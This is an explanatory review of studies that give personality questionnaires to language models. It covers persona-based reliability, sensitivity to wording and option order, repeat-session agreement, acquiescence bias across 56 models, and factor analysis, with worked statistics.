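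The preprint gives these figures for eleven of the models. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Flan-PaLM is the instruction-tuned version of PaLM.

| Model | Type | Alpha on the IPIP-NEO, lowest to highest trait | Average correlation, same trait | Average correlation, different traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | -0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | -0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
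| Mistral 7B Instruct | Tuned | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Tuned | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Tuned | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Tuned | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Tuned | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Tuned | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Tuned | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | Tuned | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
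| GPT-4o | Tuned | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Training mattered more than size. All six base models failed, and the tuned Flan-PaLM 8B did much better than the base PaLM 62B. Among tuned models, the larger ones did better. Mistral 7B Instruct failed despite being tuned.

PaLM 62B is a useful warning about reliability statistics. Its alphas were poor or negative, but its lambda-6 was at least 0.92 and its omega close to 1 on every trait. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that some items were too "easy" or "difficult" for the model, or that the items measured different things for it. Another possibility is that PaLM picked the same number for every item and changed the number only when the wording of the prompt changed. Any item would then predict all the others perfectly, so lambda-6 would be 1. But after reversal the positively keyed and reverse-keyed items would move in opposite directions.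 For a 60-item scale with 35 positively keyed and 25 reverse-keyed items, alpha would be

$$\frac{60}{59}\left(1-\frac{60}{(35-25)^2}\right)=0.41$$

and with 33 and 27 items it would be -0.68. A model that ignored the statements could therefore produce roughly the range of alphas that PaLM did.

The correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 for the larger tuned models are impressive, but they are less precise than the preprint's significance tests imply, because the tests treat the 1,250 combinations as independent although there are only 50 biographies. With 50 independent respondents, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.90 would run from 0.83 to 0.94. The agreement is clearly real, but a difference such as that between 0.80 and 0.84 means little. The preprint also gives the repeated biographies as one reason not to rely on factor analysis.

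The Big Five traits are only weakly correlated in people, but here the average correlation between different traits was around 0.4 even for the best models, and 0.55 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. That high correlation is why GPT-3.5 Turbo fails the 0.4 requirement despite its excellent alphas. Perhaps the models sort characters partly into pleasant and unpleasant ones, then answer every scale accordingly.

### The eleven other scales

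The scores also correlated with the other scales mostly as they do in people. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with achievement, 0.73 with conformity and 0.59 with security. Openness correlated with creative confidence at 0.59 to 0.84 in the larger tuned PaLM and Llama 2 models, but negatively in base PaLM. Tuned models with 62 billion parameters or more had good to excellent results for agreeableness and aggression. Larger models did not always do better, and Llama 2-Chat 7B outperformed the larger Llama 2-Chat models at linking conscientiousness to achievement.

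These scales, which psychologists would call external criteria, are not very external for a model because they are also questionnaires, answered by the same model under the same biography. A model that has just portrayed a disagreeable character only needs to understand the words to give that character a high score for hostility. Serapio-García and colleagues recognise this problem, known as common method bias, and designed a writing task to address it.

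### Setting a trait by prompt

Before the writing task, the researchers tested whether a prompt could set a trait to a chosen level. They assembled 104 adjectives that mark the low and high ends of the Big Five, such as "silent" and "talkative", and added qualifiers to make nine levels, from "extremely silent" through "a bit silent" to "extremely talkative". Combining the five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts per model.

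Setting trait levels by prompt worked very well on the larger models. When the prompt moved extraversion from the lowest to the highest level, Flan-PaLM 540B's median score rose from 1.07 to 4.98, almost the full range of the five-point scale. GPT-4o's rose from 1.02 to 4.90. In eleven of the twelve models tested, the rank correlation between the requested level and the score averaged at least 0.80 over the five traits. Mistral 7B Instruct's scores mostly followed the requested order, but its medians shifted by only 0.78 points on average.

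Setting all five traits at once was harder. The researchers tested all 32 combinations of extremely high and extremely low traits. Scores for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B still shifted by about 2.5 points per trait, but scores for Flan-PaLM 8B shifted by only 0.62. Its agreeableness score rose from 2.88 to 3.52 when the prompt changed from "extremely" disagreeable to "extremely" agreeable.

This is good evidence that the models can follow a description, and that the inventory registers the change. It is weaker evidence about personality, because the prompts and the items overlap. A prompt for high agreeableness includes the word "cooperative", and one of the items is "I value cooperation over competition".

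### From questionnaire to status updates

The researchers gave the same 2,250 descriptions to the largest model of each family and asked for Facebook status updates instead of ratings. The target was 225,000 updates from Flan-PaLM 540B and 1.125 million each from Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on real people's social media posts, then estimated the Big Five traits from the updates.

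The prompts clearly changed what the model wrote. One biography describes a 32-year-old who lives with his parents and plays video games all day. When the prompt set his neuroticism extremely low, Flan-PaLM wrote that he was truly blessed and that there wasn't a cloud in his sky. A character with extremely high neuroticism worried about drowning in the bath and being scalded in the shower.

Across the four models, inventory scores correlated 0.67 on average with the personality estimated from the updates. The researchers compare this with a correlation of 0.38 in an earlier study of people and conclude that the inventory predicts how a model behaves in a later task.

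The comparison is biased in the models' favor because they were instructed to take on extreme levels of a trait and the people were not, and a wider spread of a trait produces higher correlations. More importantly, the same description produced both the score and the text, so the two would correlate even if the score added nothing to what the prompt already specified. If both depend only on the requested level, plus unrelated noise, their correlation is the product of their separate correlations with that level. For extraversion in Flan-PaLM 540B, these were 0.97 for the inventory and 0.76 for the text, which gives 0.74. This can't be compared exactly with the reported figures, which are a different type of correlation and include prompts that targeted other traits, but it shows that the correlation can be high even if the inventory adds no information. A better test would hold the requested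 level constant and check whether characters with higher scores also write more extraverted updates.

The paper also mentions that updates for characters low in openness expressed conservative political views, and suggests that biased training data may be responsible for such associations. But the prompt for extremely low openness describes the character as "extremely socially conservative", so the model may just have been following that instruction.

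### The model or the character

A high alpha across characters is evidence about how consistently a model plays them, not about the model without a character. The correlations between tests have the same limitation, and it follows from how they are calculated. Write a model's score on a trait under prompt $p$ as $m + d_p$, where $m$ is the model's average over all prompts and $d_p$ is the change that prompt $p$ causes. If $m'$ and $d'_p$ are the corresponding values for a second test, then

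$$\mathrm{Corr}(m+d_p,\; m'+d'_p)=\mathrm{Corr}(d_p,\; d'_p)$$

The averages don't affect the convergent and criterion figures. They don't affect alpha either, because adding a constant to every respondent's answers doesn't change any variance. If different training had made GPT-4o half a point more agreeable under every prompt, its reliability, convergent and criterion figures would all be the same, provided that no answers reached the end of the scale. So these figures cannot validate $m$, the number people usually mean when they call one model more agreeable than another.

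The two inventories gave different results for $m$. On the BFI, Flan-PaLM's median agreeableness rose with model size, from 3.33 to 3.67 to 3.89. On the IPIP-NEO, only extraversion and conscientiousness rose noticeably. The results differed even though scores on the two inventories correlate at about 0.9 across characters for the larger models.

Serapio-García and colleagues call the personality "synthetic" throughout and say they aim to evaluate how well models can emulate human traits. They suggest that the abilities behind instruction-following and language understanding also produce the consistent answers, which fits the finding that reliability improved with training and size. In Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), a news article about the journal version, Serapio-García warns against blindly trusting human survey instruments, because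 a chatbot can report being very agreeable and then behave aggressively under the same prompts.

They also defend using biographies to create the variation that the statistics need. Rerunning a model with random sampling also produces some variation, but it can't link a score on one test to a score on another, as a biography can. Varying the wording also tests whether the results depend on one particular prompt. These are sound reasons for the design, but they leave open the question about the model without a biography.

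Elsewhere they make broader claims, writing of "latent" personality levels in the models and proposing the method as an auditing tool that could predict toxic behaviour before a model's release. The evidence supports a narrower use. If a company plans to give its chatbot a personality through a prompt, an inventory taken under that prompt can show whether the model has understood the description. Auditing how the chatbot behaves without such a prompt would need separate evidence.

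### What later work has tested

Later researchers have examined whether scores stay stable under rewording that preserves the meaning (often they don't), whether the Big Five structure appears when the respondents are models instead of characters, and whether an unprompted model's scores predict its behaviour. Others have tested the claim about characters.

Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, found that GPT-4's answers had promising psychometric properties when the model was given generic character descriptions, but GPT-3.5's did not. With specific demographic profiles, both models did poorly. A high alpha therefore applies only to the model and set of characters tested, and a researcher who changes the characters has to check it again.

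When a model simulates survey respondents, its answers can also be too consistent to resemble people's. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), most citizens form their political opinions issue by issue, while simulated citizens hold opinions that are too consistent with one another. The high correlations between different Big Five traits may be a similar fault.

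Later work has given more support to the causal effect of the prompts. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* showed it only for writing style, but *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) compares models with and without a trait prompt and reports effects on capability and safety. A developer could measure these effects of the prompt without giving the model an inventory.

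Some researchers now accept the narrower interpretation from the start. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) have a character describe itself on a rating scale and then act in scenarios, and they measure the character's consistency by the correlation between the two. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, go further, arguing that models' test answers don't fully meet any of six defining features of personality, including stability over time and consistency across situations. They count the status updates as support for a link with behaviour, but weigh them against studies in which self-reports failed to predict honesty or social bias. However, they mix results from models with and without assigned characters. If a model's answers change because it was told to play a different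 person, that isn't evidence that its own tendencies are unstable.

*Stable Personas* (2026) comes closest to separating the effect of the character from that of the model. Several models answered an ADHD questionnaire repeatedly, either as characters with different degrees of symptoms or with no character. The assigned character accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and the choice of model for 0.3%, though the first figure depends partly on how different the researchers made the characters. Scores without a character were relatively unstable, with a mean standard deviation of 4.45 points. In the role with the strongest symptoms, the standard deviation was 1.55 for Gemini and 1.95 for Llama, but one model varied almost as much (4.25) in a role with moderate symptoms as models did without a character. The questionnaire isn't a Big Five inventory, but the result suggests that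 reliability measured with characters may overstate the same model's reliability without one.

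## Rewording, reordering and repeating the questions

The order of the answer options on a questionnaire has nothing to do with how extraverted a respondent is, and neither does a line break before the answer. If a model's score changes when a researcher alters such a detail, the score partly reflects the detail. Since 2023 several groups have tested how much such changes affect scores, mostly without giving the model a detailed character to play. They disagree about whether the scores are reliable, largely because they changed different things and calculated different statistics.

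### Repeatability and reliability

Suppose three models rate the statement "Make friends easily" 20 times each, with the options listed from "very accurate" (5) to "very inaccurate" (1). Model A always picks the first option, model B the middle one and model C the last, whatever the statement. A researcher then reverses the order of the options and runs the test another 20 times on each model.

| Model | Score in all 20 runs, original order | Score in all 20 runs, reversed order |
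|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 5 |

Each of the three models gets the same score every time the test is repeated in the same order, so the test-retest correlation across the models is 1. The correlation between scores from the two orders is -1, because the most extraverted model in one order is the least extraverted in the other. The scores are repeatable, meaning that the same procedure gives the same result, but they aren't reliable across two versions of the test that should be equivalent.

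More repetitions don't solve this. Suppose that each version of a test shifts a model's score by an amount with variance $\sigma_V^2$, and each run adds independent noise with variance $\sigma_E^2$. If the researcher averages $r$ runs on each of $m$ versions, the error variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{mr}$$

Extra runs reduce only the second term, which is already zero for model A, so running ten versions once each is better than running one version ten times.

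Real models show milder forms of the problem. Song and colleagues proposed counting an answer as valid only if it stays the same when the options are reversed, a condition they call option-order symmetry. When they reversed the options for GPT-2 XL, a small early model, its average openness score fell only from 3.30 to 2.95. But the standard deviation of the item scores fell from 1.63 to 0.47, so the model had switched from extreme answers to answers near the middle. *LMLPA* (2024) reports a similar test of GPT-4-Turbo on the 44-item Big Five Inventory, in which 16 answers were inconsistent after the reversal.

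### Formatting, reversed options and negation

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, tested a much wider range of questionnaires. They took 693 statements from 39 instruments on personality, moral beliefs and attitudes to subjects such as immigration and the police, and asked each model whether it agreed, yes or no. They tested 17 models, most of them open models with at most 13 billion parameters, but also GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They set the temperature to zero throughout, so random sampling could not explain a changed answer.

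Some models gave few or no valid answers after a trivial change of format. Falcon-7B gave valid answers to every question, but to none when the researchers added a space after a colon. Llama 2 13B gave valid answers to only 3% of the questions when the prompt ended in "Answer?" instead of "Answer:".

Models that still answered often changed their answers. Across eight format changes, GPT-4 kept between 88% and 95% of its original answers and Flan-T5-XL kept at least 96%. BLOOMZ-7B1, which always gave a valid answer, kept between 48% and 93%, while a model that guessed would keep about half. Punctuation does not explain all of these changes. In some of the sample prompts with different separators, Shu and colleagues also ask whether the statement is true or false instead of whether the model agrees.

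They then made larger changes to the prompts for 15 of the models. When they reversed the order of the two options, all 15 models gave the same answer more often than chance, and most did so more than 70% of the time. Most were also more consistent than chance when "true" and "false" replaced "yes" and "no". However, a model that agrees with every item would be perfectly consistent on both tests.

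Negating a statement exposes such a model, because the correct answer is then the opposite one. Shu and colleagues reversed "Poor people often lack a competitive drive to get ahead" both with a negative word ("do not lack") and without one ("have a competitive drive"). On negated statements, 10 of the 15 models scored near or below 50%, the level expected from guessing. All 15 did worse on rewrites without a negative word than on those with one.

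Not every failure is a contradiction, because a person could sensibly reject both "Poor people often lack a competitive drive" and "Poor people have a competitive drive" as generalisations about millions of people. Shu and colleagues assume people would answer consistently, but they didn't test any people.

They set a threshold of 60% consistency on all four tests (true/false, reversed options and the two kinds of negation), and only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met it. This threshold is low. If a model has a settled answer to a share $s$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected consistency is $s+(1-s)/2$, which reaches 60% when $s$ is only 20%.

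Adding a persona made negation consistency worse on average, even when the prompt said only "You are a normal person". Describing the model as an extravert helped on questionnaires about extraversion but not on unrelated ones. These results are compatible with the high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues obtained with personas, because alpha compares different items under the same prompt, whereas Shu and colleagues compared two versions of the same item.

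### Two sessions five days apart

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, repeated the questions unchanged. Seven models answered six questionnaires with 21 scales in total, then answered them again five days later, after an instruction to pretend to be human. The researchers tested only GPT-3 in December 2022, then added six other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, in June 2024 because a peer reviewer asked for more.

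They measured the agreement between sessions mainly with weighted kappa,

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between the two sessions' answers to the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the answers were paired at random. Identical answers give 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse agreement gives a negative value.

Kappa ranged from -0.80, for GPT-4o on social anxiety, to 1.00 on several scales. Llama 3 was the most consistent model overall, while GPT-4 had negative values on 7 of the 21 scales. Bodroža and colleagues conclude that temporal stability is limited. This is fair for some of the models, but kappa can be misleading when answers barely vary.

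On the four-item altruism scale, for example, readers can work out three models' scored answers from the published means and standard deviations, but not which item received the 4.

| Model | One session | The other session | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 5, 5, 5, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 4 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 4 | 0.00 |
| Mixtral | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | Undefined |

GPT-4's two sessions differ by one point on one item. But because one session's answers are all 5s, the answers would match on three items out of four however they were paired. The observed and expected disagreements are therefore equal, and kappa is 0. Mixtral gave the same answers in both sessions, and its kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

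GPT-4 also had a kappa of 0.00 on public self-consciousness (concern about how one appears to others). The published figures imply that it scored 0 in one session and 13 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 21. A kappa of 0.00 can therefore occur with either a negligible or a large change in score.

Kappa compares individual answers, but researchers usually interpret the score for the whole scale. GPT-4's conscientiousness score on the Big Five questionnaire was 3.67 in both sessions, despite a kappa of -0.20. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) describes a similar case, in which answers to the neuroticism items changed between sessions but the score stayed at 3.25. The models may have had a stable overall level of the trait, or the changes may have cancelled out.

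The intraclass correlation, which Bodroža and colleagues also report, depends in the same way on how much the respondents differ. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, GPT-5-mini answered as a set of personas, and its average correlation over repeated calls was 0.825. The noise between calls had a variance of about 0.10, and the total variance was about 0.62, on a scale where human answers have a variance of 1. If the personas had differed from one another only as much as the calls did, the same noise would have given a correlation of 0.5.

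Two sessions are also too few to show whether time contributed to the changes. With random sampling, some answers might have changed just as much after five minutes.

### The case for GPT-3.5

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5 the Big Five Inventory in every combination of five instructions, five item wordings, ten languages, five ways of labelling the options and two option orders, which makes 2,500 versions. They also shuffled the items and presented 17 to 27 at a time.

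GPT-3.5's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4 on each trait over the 2,500 versions, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. About 3% of the results were outliers, nearly all from versions in Arabic or Chinese that used numbered options in descending order. In a separate test repeated every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, the average scores hardly changed.

Huang and colleagues call this satisfactory internal consistency, but that term refers to how items relate to each other, which isn't quite what they measured. They acknowledge that they couldn't use Cronbach's alpha after rewording and translating the items. The human comparison has the same weakness as the one Miotto and colleagues made for GPT-3, because it compares one model's variation with differences between people.

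GPT-4-Turbo, which they also describe as stable, does not do well even by this standard. Its standard deviations were 0.72 to 0.87, about as large as the differences between people. Its average extraversion was 3.58, against 3.89 for GPT-3.5. If a researcher tested each model once, using a randomly chosen version of the questionnaire, GPT-4-Turbo would score higher on extraversion about 37% of the time, assuming roughly normal distributions.

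Averaging over all versions can hide the large effect of a single change. Most of the changes moved GPT-3.5's average by less than 0.15 points. But two wordings of the items that were supposed to mean the same thing gave extraversion scores about 0.44 points apart, a difference that a researcher using only one of them would miss.

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, found that presenting the questions in different ways produced significantly different scores on all five traits, both for ChatGPT and for three Llama 2 models. They argue that no presentation is the correct one, so the score depends on an arbitrary decision by the researcher, and they recommend against using such tests to measure a model's personality.

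Huang and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because Gupta and colleagues took the most likely answer, while they used averages. Statistical significance probably matters too. In the data from the 2,500 versions, one of the instructions raised openness by 0.14 points compared with the others. This effect was small, but it was highly significant because there were so many results. Both groups could therefore be looking at similar effects, with one testing whether they exist and the other whether they are large.

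The argument about arbitrary choices still holds for any study that uses a single prompt. It is weaker against a study that averages results over many versions of the prompt and reports their spread.

### Paraphrases, item order and conversation history

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) extended these tests to much larger models in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*. They combined the Big Five Inventory with a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and gave the models the 71 items in 250 orders and with 100 paraphrases of each item. They ran their main tests at temperature zero on open models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

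Larger models gave more stable answers, but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation for a single question was above 0.3. Paraphrasing produced more variation than reordering in the four models above 50 billion parameters, though not in the 19 smaller ones. Items rewritten to suit a language model, such as "Focuses on negative aspects" in place of "Is depressed, blue", were no more stable than the originals.

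Tosato and colleagues go well beyond this evidence when they infer that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. Such deviations partly cancel out when the researcher averages eight or ten items into a trait score, unless they all go in the same direction. Huang and colleagues considered their figure of about 0.4 satisfactory, although it is larger and applies to whole trait scores. Their versions differed more, however, because they included ten languages.

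The two groups also disagree about item order. In 100 of their versions, Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between the original order, one fixed shuffle and random shuffles. But they compared average scores, which can stay the same even if each new order changes some answers.

Order can matter only if the model sees more than one item. At temperature zero, a model that gets each question in a fresh conversation gives the same answers however the list is shuffled. To study conversation history, Tosato and colleagues therefore used paraphrases, and compared isolated questions with questions that followed the model's earlier answers. History made the models below 50 billion parameters much less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues found in *CAPE* that history improved consistency across seven models.

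A capable model can use its earlier answers as a guide, but they may distract a weaker model. Answers that are more consistent within a conversation aren't necessarily more reliable, because an accidental first answer could influence all the later ones.

Reasoning before answering made answers less consistent in most cases. Tosato and colleagues tested this on several model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, at a temperature of 0.6. They suggest that the model writes a different justification each time, which leads to different ratings.

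### Studies from 2026

Most early results come from models that are now several generations old. In studies published in 2026, variation between exact repetitions of a question is rarely the main problem. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found very little variation over five trials under neutral conditions, but scores changed with the location described in the context. The changes were limited for plain models and largest for AutoGen, an agent system, whose conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points on the benchmark's scale in several locations.

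In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a questionnaire about eating. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 separate runs gave the same answer. After nine exchanges of neutral conversation, however, symptom scores had risen for four of the five models tested, a change that averaging the 50 runs would not have revealed.

Models can also repeat an answer because they rely on a shortcut. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the 31 models' repeated answers to "I don't like changes" had an average standard deviation of only 0.21 for the same simulated person. The models seem to have relied on one detail of the description, which was how relevant the person had said certain changes were to them. If the changes weren't relevant, the models tended to assume the person disliked change.

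*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (September 2026), the closest recent counterpart to Shu and colleagues' work, compares nine models with people, providing the human baseline that most earlier studies lacked. When a personality item appeared twice, people gave the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with 54% for a Qwen model and 99% for a Gemma model. Seven of the nine models were above the human average. When questions about values were reworded, people answered consistently about 85% of the time, a model called Scout did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight models always did.

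If 27% of people's answers change by at least one point when a question is repeated, the standard deviation within a person is at least $\sqrt{0.27/2}$, or about 0.37. The deviation of slightly above 0.3 that Tosato and colleagues found would therefore be normal for a human respondent on a similar five-point scale.

Answers that never change are a flaw for researchers who use models in place of people, but desirable for those who want to measure the model itself. Even then, they may reflect a fixed response habit. Scout repeated its answers about 93% of the time, yet contradicted itself on opposing items about 21% of the time.

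Option order also affects answers. Reversing the options for a question about attention to politics lowered the share of people choosing the first category in the original coding by about 4.4 percentage points. Among the models, the effect varied in size and direction, so a correction based on people, or on one model, could make another model's score less accurate.

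## Whether the Big Five structure appears across 244 models

Language models often give contradictory answers to opposing items, as Scout did. Someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted", but *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that models often agree with both. The study compared the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire with those of about a million people who had taken it online.

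The acquiescence score is the average for the positively keyed items minus the average for the reverse-keyed items, after the usual reversal of the reverse-keyed scores. A respondent who always chooses the strongest agreement gets 5 on the positively keyed items and 1 on the others, a difference of 4. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. About one person in nine scored at least as high as GPT-4, so its score is within the human range, but the scores of the other two models are far outside it.

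### How constant agreement changes a score

Suppose a model's true extraversion is 3.5 on a five-point scale, but it adds 0.75 to every answer. Its positively keyed items average 4.25. Its reverse-keyed items average 3.25 instead of 2.5, and reversing the 3.25 gives 2.75. The two scores differ by 1.5, the same difference that Sühr and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

If half the items are reverse-keyed, the errors cancel out and the model gets the correct score of 3.5. With eight positively keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones, it gets 3.95. A researcher who used only positively keyed items would report a very extraverted model (4.25), while one who used only reverse-keyed items would report a slightly introverted one (2.75).

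Constant agreement affects Cronbach's alpha even more. Imagine a group of models that all have exactly the same extraversion and differ only in how much they lean towards agreeing. Let the lean have a variance of $\sigma_b^2$ across models and let each answer also contain independent noise with a variance of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. For a ten-item scale with $q$ reverse-keyed items,

$$\alpha=\frac{10}{9}\left(1-\frac{10(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)}{(10-2q)^2\sigma_b^2+10\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

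If the two variances are equal, alpha depends only on the number of reverse-keyed items.

| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.26 | -0.48 | -1.11 |

With no reverse-keyed items, alpha is excellent by the usual standard, even though the models don't differ in extraversion at all. *Plausible but Not Valid* sensibly guards against such inflated figures by scoring each simulated population on how close its alpha comes to the human value. An alpha that is too high therefore lowers the score, as does one that is too low.

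### Response bias in 56 models

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) found almost the same pattern in real data. They tested 56 instruction-tuned models, each as a single respondent without a persona. Ten were proprietary, including three GPT-5.4 models and three Claude models, and 46 were open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO and 24 measures of risk preference, which included questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The researchers presented each item in a new conversation at temperature zero. They compared the models' answers with existing answers from 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk.

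They describe the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the respondent's lean towards high or low answers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for a positively keyed item and -1 for a reverse-keyed one. If $\bar R_f$ and $\bar R_r$ are a respondent's average raw answers to the two kinds of item, the estimates are

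$$\hat\theta=m+\tfrac12(\bar R_f-\bar R_r),\qquad \hat b=\tfrac12(\bar R_f+\bar R_r)-m$$

For the model in the earlier example, the raw averages are 4.25 and 3.25. The formulas correctly give a trait of 3.5 and a lean of 0.75.

The same reasoning provides a simple test for a whole group of respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with positively keyed items will agree less with reverse-keyed ones, so their average responses to the two sets of items will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in how much they lean toward agreeing regardless of content, the correlation will be positive. Meyer and colleagues found that the correlation had opposite signs in people and models on all five traits.

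| Trait | Correlation across 56 models | Correlation across 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | -0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | -0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | -0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | -0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | -0.82 |

Under their model, if the correlation is $\rho$, the lean accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the stable differences between respondents. For neuroticism, this share is 84% in language models and 9% in people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% in language models and from 9% to 16% in people.

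These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that 80% or 90% of each answer is bias. If every model had the same trait level, even a tiny lean would account for all the stable differences between them. The absolute size of the lean also matters, and the proprietary models did better on that measure. Their typical lean was about the same as the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as large for openness and extraversion.

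Large models have the bias too. Among the open-weight models, larger ones had only slightly less of it, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The correlation was also positive, though weaker, among the ten proprietary models. Excluding the five models that gave the same number for every item lowers the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still implies that the bias accounts for more than three quarters of the differences.

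Meyer and colleagues also compare each model with an average person, computed from the whole human sample. Their index averages the size of the lean over 14 personality and risk measures. The average person scores 0.09, the proprietary models 0.23 and the open-weight models 0.48. They argue that averaging removes the noise in people's answers. But averaging also cancels out opposite leans, so the average person is less biased than most people in the sample.

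Some models leaned towards agreement (acquiescence) and others towards disagreement, so a general habit of pleasing the user doesn't easily explain the lean. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause open. The lean was stable within an inventory but less stable between questionnaires and tasks, so a single correction for each model probably wouldn't work everywhere.

### Reliability and the share of reversed items

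Across all 29 tests (five traits and 24 measures of risk preference), the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated -0.95 with the average correlation between items for the models. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha across the 56 models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced tests it fell to around zero or below, with a minimum of -0.52. In people, the correlation was weaker, at -0.41, and balanced tests remained reasonably consistent.

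Behavioural tasks had the same weakness. In a lottery task, the equivalent of a reverse-keyed item is a question where the risky option is labelled A instead of B. Without such questions, a model that always chooses B appears strongly risk-seeking, and its scores appear highly reliable.

Meyer and colleagues tested whether the pattern arises because models handle negated statements badly, as Shu and colleagues had found. They removed the reverse-keyed personality items that contain a negation, and the correlations hardly changed. The pattern also remained when they showed the model its earlier answers, reversed the answer options or read the probabilities directly. The correlation stayed between -0.83 and -0.95 in all ten versions of the procedure, and it was about the same in models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

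Reversing the options for every item only moves the lean to the other end of the scale. Meyer and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, reversing them for half the items, which might separate the lean from the trait without having to write opposite statements.

### What factor analysis looks for

A balanced test removes the lean from a trait score, but only factor analysis can show whether the test measures five separate traits. Suppose people rate four statements, and their answers correlate as follows.

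| | Make friends easily | Talk a lot | Work hard | Finish tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make friends easily | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Talk a lot | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Work hard | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Finish tasks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could have produced this table. Two are enough here, one influencing the items about company and the other the items about work. An item's loading is the strength of its connection to its factor. Here the loading is 0.77, because 0.77 × 0.77 is about 0.6. The two factors correlate at about 0.17, which accounts for the correlations of 0.1 between the two groups of items. Psychologists would probably name the factors extraversion and conscientiousness.

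Now suppose the same four items all correlate at 0.6 in a group of language models. A single factor with loadings of 0.77 explains all the correlations. Yet alpha for each two-item scale is 0.75 in both groups, because it depends only on the correlation within the scale. The correlation between the two scale scores is 0.125 in people and 0.75 in models, and 0.75 is the highest possible value for scales this short and noisy. A researcher who calculated only alpha would conclude that both scales worked equally well in the two groups, even though in models they measure the same thing.

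Before using a test in a new population, such as speakers of another language, psychologists therefore check its measurement invariance. This means that respondents with the same trait level have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In the notation of Sühr and colleagues,

$$F(x\mid w,v)=F(x\mid w)$$

where $x$ is the set of answers, $w$ is the trait level and $v$ is the group. For example, a model might reject "I like to go to parties" because it has no body. Its extraversion score would then be too low compared with a person's, whatever else it had in common with that person.

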